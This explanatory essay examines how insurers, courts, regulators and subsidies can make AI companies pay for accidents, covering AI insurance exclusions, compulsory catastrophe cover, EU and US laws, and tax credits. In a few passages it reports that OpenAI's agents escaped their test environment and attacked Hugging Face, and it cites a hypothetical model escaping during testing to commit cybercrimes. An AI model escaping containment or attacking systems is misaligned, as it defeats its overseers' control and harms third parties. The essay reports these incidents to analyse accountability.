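Cruise's passengers could take a Waymo or an ordinary taxi, and most OpenAI customers could move to Claude more easily than airlines could replace the 737 MAX. Easy switching alone doesn't make accidents costly for companies, or OpenAI would have suffered more than it did. Its customers had no good reason to switch, since the attack hadn't harmed them and the main alternative had a similar problem.

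Cruise's accident had a victim anyone could sympathise with, and video showed what happened to her. The victim at Hugging Face was a company, and few people outside the industry would know what it had lost, which probably reduced public anger. However, Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry although nobody died immediately, so an accident can have that effect without a visible victim if people can imagine how much worse it could have been.

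The companies' openness may also have mattered. California officials thought Cruise had hidden the worst part of its accident from them. OpenAI described the attack publicly in July, and outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research examined it and published their findings in August. A more secretive response might have harmed OpenAI more than the attack did.

Cruise was also much easier to close than OpenAI would be. Cruise earned little, and its owner had a large and profitable car business. OpenAI expects $35 billion in revenue this year and has no such parent. But it needs investors to cover its losses, so after a more serious accident, the first threat to the company might be that it couldn't raise money.

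The clearest difference is that Cruise needed a permit, so California could stop it from carrying passengers without waiting for any of them to lose confidence. Tesla's experience suggests how much this matters. Its Autopilot needed no driverless permit because a human driver remained responsible for the car. In 2024, the federal regulator linked misuse of Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had to update the software in about two million cars, but it kept selling them, even though the victims were at least as visible as Cruise's and drivers could have bought other cars.

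OpenAI needs no comparable permit to train or sell a model. The American government can still intervene, and it briefly blocked the release of Anthropic's Fable in the summer of 2026, according to Ramp Economics Lab. But after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided for itself which work to pause, and it says it will resume training when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place.

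## Insurers, courts and laws that can make safety compulsory

OpenAI has no permit that a regulator could suspend, but other institutions can make carelessness expensive. Insurers can charge an AI company more or refuse to cover it, courts can make it pay its victims, and lawmakers can fine it or ban its product. By December 2026 all three had started to act, though they had done far more about everyday losses than about catastrophes.

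### How insurers make companies careful

Liability insurance can make any company, including an airline, less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers counter it by making customers pay the first part of each loss, charging risky customers more, requiring certain precautions, and rejecting claims from customers who broke the terms.

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year to insure an AI agent that approves refunds. The insurer offers a 30% discount if a person checks every large refund, and the checks cost $200,000 a year. The company saves $100,000 a year by doing the checks. But the insurer has to verify that they happen, or companies that skip them will claim the discount too.

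Insurers have influenced safety rules for more than a century. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its codes become law only when state or local governments adopt them. Governments almost always do, partly because insurers consider how rigorously each community enforces the codes.

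Sometimes a company can't do business without insurance. In 2012, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil terminals refuse ships without it, so Iran's exports fell sharply. Companies that use AI could face a similar problem on a smaller scale. The insurance broker Gallagher warns builders in *What construction companies should know* that a gap in their AI cover can affect their bids and whether clients will consider them.

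### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Until recently, most American business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they probably cover many of the losses it causes. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers, introduced three AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies.

| Form | What it excludes if generative AI is the cause |
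|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

These exclusions are broad. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The forms exclude any harm "arising out of" such a system. In Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, lawyers warn that this phrase can exclude losses only incidentally connected to AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for other kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors from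 lawsuits.

Insurers quickly sought approval for AI exclusions. CSIS counts more than 60 that filed for them in 2026, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

An insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to implement its exclusions immediately, according to *The coverage gap*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July, a vice president at ISO's parent company who had helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law still described the rollout as limited around the time of Anthropic's stock market listing. Insurers have a commercial reason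 to hesitate, since a customer that uses AI everywhere may switch to an insurer that still covers AI.

CSIS fears that many companies will treat uninsurable uses of AI as if the law had banned them. This seems premature while so few insurers apply the exclusions, and a company with enough money can choose to bear the risk itself. A more basic problem is that exclusions apply equally to careful and careless users, so they give a company a reason to use less AI but not to use safer AI. An uninsured company must pay for its own mistakes, which may make it more careful, but if it goes bankrupt, its victims may get very little.

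### New cover and the standards attached to it

A few insurers now cover AI risks that other policies exclude. In June 2026, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern their AI before covering them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist start-up, has published a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which includes requirements for security and reliability.

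These policies give companies a direct reason to choose safer AI, but the coverage is still small. One customer can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of it, according to CSIS. Some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, according to Bloomberg Law, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain a large language model, so an insurer could use that exclusion to reject claims involving most of the AI that businesses buy.

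Insurers also can't easily see which models a customer uses, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. Cyber insurance had the same difficulty. CSIS writes that insurers' requirements determined corporate cybersecurity in practice, but that the market matured without a way to verify companies' precautions. Without verification, a company may learn to give the right answers on a questionnaire but not become much more secure. CSIS therefore wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems, and to build a database of AI incidents that insurers could use to set prices.

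### Thousands of claims at once

Insurance works best when customers' accidents are unrelated. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects ten claims a year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 0.2%, so $20 million in premiums would almost always be enough. Now suppose every customer relies on the same AI model, and claims arise only from a fault that affects them all at once. Each year, the insurer would have a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion.

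Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but would struggle if a widely used model failed and thousands of its users claimed at once, according to *The coverage gap*. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different kinds of insurance. Developers of the most popular models may therefore be the hardest to insure, even if their models are the most reliable.

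### The case for compulsory insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published by Cristian Trout in December 2025, examines when insurance makes an industry safer. Insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. This is possible only if companies would otherwise take too little care, for reasons an insurer can correct.

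Trout separates accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt non-customers, and small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the customer can complain or leave, so insurers have little to add. He expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt non-customers. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

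Developers have several reasons to neglect such disasters, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. They also underinvest in safety research because rivals can copy the results. An insurer that covers every leading developer benefits from paying for this research whichever company uses the results, because safer developers make fewer claims.

Whether an insurer makes this effort depends on several conditions:

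- It should have a lot of money at stake in each policy. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention.
- It should specialise in the industry. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds.
- It should preferably be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because they gain directly when losses fall.
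- It should face little competition. Otherwise a rival insurer can wait until it has made a customer safer and then offer that customer a lower price.
- The law should preferably make companies liable even if they weren't negligent. If liability depends on falling below the industry's standards, an insurer can save money by keeping those standards low.

Studies of pollution insurance give this theory some support. Insurance against small, frequent spills sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against catastrophic pollution seems to have reduced harm.

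But catastrophic AI risk meets several of these conditions poorly. An insurer entering a new market usually sells small policies and uses the claims to learn how much to charge. It can't do this if the first claim might bankrupt it, so it tends to stay out. Trout finds that insurers price a danger fairly well once they know about it, even with poor data, as they have with nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they had overlooked, such as terrorism before September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. AI could produce both known and overlooked dangers. Insurance also couldn't deter a developer from causing human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

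Trout doesn't expect adequate cover to appear by itself, so he proposes making it compulsory for the few developers at the frontier. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from a financially strong insurer. The policy could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and developers could not use insurers they owned. Trout thinks insurers are unlikely to offer policies above $500 million. If none offered the required cover, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make existing insurers cover them jointly.

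Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the policy's limit per year. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Anthropic's sales reached almost $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so the premium would be less than 0.3% of its annualised revenue, and a discount for good behaviour would hardly affect the company's decisions. Compulsory insurance would have to work mainly through the insurer's inspections and its power to refuse the cover a developer needs to operate lawfully.

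The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could judge one developer's technical risk accurately, given the insurance industry's record in cybersecurity. Trout agrees that this will be hard, but says insurers can still require specific precautions and charge more as a developer expands, which would make rushing less profitable. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

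### Who pays when a model causes harm

In the United States, a victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

Skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident it would prevent (P) multiplied by the loss (L). For example, if a $1 million test would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million accident, skipping it is negligent because the test costs less than the $5 million of expected harm.

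Judges and juries rarely have such numbers for AI, so they often compare a company with its industry. But a company can still be found negligent when its rivals were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lacking a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can gain legal force in the same way, because courts can use them to decide what counts as reasonable care.

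A company that uses an AI model may have to pay for its mistakes even if another company developed it. Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a discount for a bereaved passenger, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline honour it. AI suppliers' contracts often cap their liability, according to CSIS, so much of the risk stays with their business customers, as it does in Tsoy's model.

American courts have dealt with several important cases:

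- In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated copies of their books. This was about a third of its revenue that year.
- Also in 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, although it held the driver mostly responsible.
- In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed its chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. A judge had earlier allowed one family to sue over the app as a defective product.
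- The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI.
- Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. It says that Google's AI search summaries invented a government lawsuit against it and that customers cancelled their contracts.

Anthropic's settlement, by far the largest of these, was over copying books, not a dangerous model. Insurance Journal cites a study which found that American AI lawsuits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, with patent and copyright claims among the most common. RAND also finds that lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. Authors and inventors can say exactly what they own and who used it, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that a model helped the attacker. Settlements also leave the legal questions open, so future victims can't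 rely on them as precedents.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for people to claim compensation. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If the company defies a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume this if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove.

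The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Bystanders can claim as well as customers, and the law sets no upper limit on damages. But businesses can't use it to recover their own losses, and it doesn't cover purely financial harm or discrimination. A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these claims, but the European Commission abandoned it in early 2025.

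No court has yet had time to decide how the rules apply to a frontier model. Misuse cases will be especially difficult because the victim of a chatbot-assisted crime would have to convince a court that weak safeguards made the chatbot defective.

### When the bill is larger than the company

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it doesn't have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an AI disaster would do $1 trillion of damage and the developer could pay only $100 billion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 2,000 prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, but saves the developer only $50 million in expected damages. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, the developer would lose money by adopting it, even though the benefit to society is five times the cost.

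The leading developers can cover larger liabilities than they could a year ago. In his 2025 paper, Trout thought a sudden liability of $20 billion might bankrupt Anthropic. By October 2026 the company had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi, though it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Its funds should cover most accidents, but not the worst. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI model helped to start a similar pandemic, the damage would be more than ten times the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed.

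Insurance would fill very little of this gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that by October 2025 OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Anthropic told its investors that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

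The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The developer would then pay for endangering people while it still had the money. Judges would have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster, which experts would dispute. If a catastrophe happened without a smaller accident first, courts would have had no chance to impose these damages beforehand.

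### Which laws can keep a model off the market

Unlike liability, which applies after somebody has been hurt, legislation can require precautions in advance. The European Union's AI Act is the most far-reaching such law for frontier developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

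Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so compliance is a condition of selling in one of the world's largest markets. These powers are a few months old, and their effect will depend on how willing the Commission is to use them against products that European businesses need.

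The AI Act also regulates high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Makers of these systems will have to show that a system meets the requirements before they sell it, rather like an aircraft maker seeking certification, although in many cases they can do the assessment themselves. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

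American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. This makes a previously voluntary commitment legally binding, though each developer still writes its own plan and can revise it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

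New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic earned $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the publicity from a violation would probably worry it more than the fine.

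Lawmakers have become interested in audits because a developer can publish a safety plan and ignore it. California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but an unfavourable report doesn't take a model off the market unless some authority acts on it.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It might still have some legal effect if judges come to treat its commitments as evidence of reasonable care.

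| Measure | Main requirement | Can it stop a sale? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | Yes |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people harmed by defects | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | No |
| Illinois law | Undergo audits from 2028 | Not through an audit alone |
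| White House accord | Adopt internal controls and outside audits | No |

The American government restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026, but it used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners. These controls give an administration great power over a particular model, but they don't set out in advance how safe developers must make their models.

### Do safety rules protect large companies?

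Critics object that regulation helps the large companies it is supposed to restrain. A $2 million audit would take 0.004% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion, but 4% from one with $50 million. The larger developer also has lawyers who can help write the next rules. If regulation drives out smaller rivals, customers may have less choice without getting a safer product.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. The main duties in California and New York apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a small company could still release a dangerous model, especially as training becomes cheaper. Compulsory insurance could also put small companies at a disadvantage. Trout wants to bar developers from insuring themselves, partly because the largest could easily do it while smaller firms struggled to find cover. But if the leading developers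 jointly owned the insurer, they might set terms that kept newcomers out, so the government would need to supervise it.

Developers will find it harder to escape a safety law by moving to a country with weaker rules if the law applies to sales instead of laboratories. A developer in California or Beijing has to obey the AI Act if it sells in Europe, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to meet American efficiency standards. A company could leave the European market, but it would lose a lot of revenue. Rules on research are easier to escape, since a laboratory can train a model abroad before it sells anything.

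Open models are harder to control. A business that builds a commercial product on one is still liable for defects under the European directive and still needs insurance, so it has a reason to choose the model carefully. A criminal has no such reason and can download a model from any country that allows it. Strict rules for commercial developers could push such users towards models with fewer safeguards. This is a good reason for the law to cover the most capable open models, as the AI Act does, but no national law can recall copies people already have.

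### Rewarding safety instead

Governments could also pay for safety. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues for rewards at a time when American politicians are reluctant to impose new restrictions. A subsidy for safeguards that protect strangers can correct the externality much as a penalty can.

Arbel's main proposal is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the one that encouraged drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases after 1983. Those companies already had money, but the credit changed how they spent it. AI developers may need a similar incentive. According to Arbel, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but gave it only 1% to 2%.

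Arbel also suggests a credit for customers who choose certified AI services. With a 10% credit, a business spending $1 million a year would get back $100,000, which might persuade it to accept a somewhat less convenient model. Foreign developers would have the same reason as domestic ones to seek certification. But the credit could cost taxpayers a lot. If all of Anthropic's sales qualified, a 10% credit would cost about $6.8 billion a year at the company's third-quarter sales pace.

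Other rewards could be cheaper. Arbel proposes preference in government contracts and a prestigious national award for safety research. In *AI needs the equivalent of the ‘black box’ in aviation*, Murdick and Vogel (2025) suggest legal protection and tax incentives for companies that report incidents. Contracts would help only if the government wanted the safeguards, and in its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its buying power to oppose them.

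Any subsidy also needs a definition of safety that companies can't easily exploit. Many safety scores rise just because a model becomes more capable, so a developer might collect the subsidy for work it would have done anyway. Arbel replies that companies already have such strong reasons to improve capability that elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would make little sense, and he favours audits. But a company could keep the money without an elaborate scheme, by relabelling some of its existing research as safety work.

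Arbel's example of a company that profits from safety is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let competitors use the design. Three years earlier, Ford had offered seat belts for $9 and gained no competitive edge. Volvo became one of the world's best-known car brands. But American law didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal. Volvo's success shows that a careful company can prosper, but it doesn't show that rivals will quickly adopt the same safety measures.
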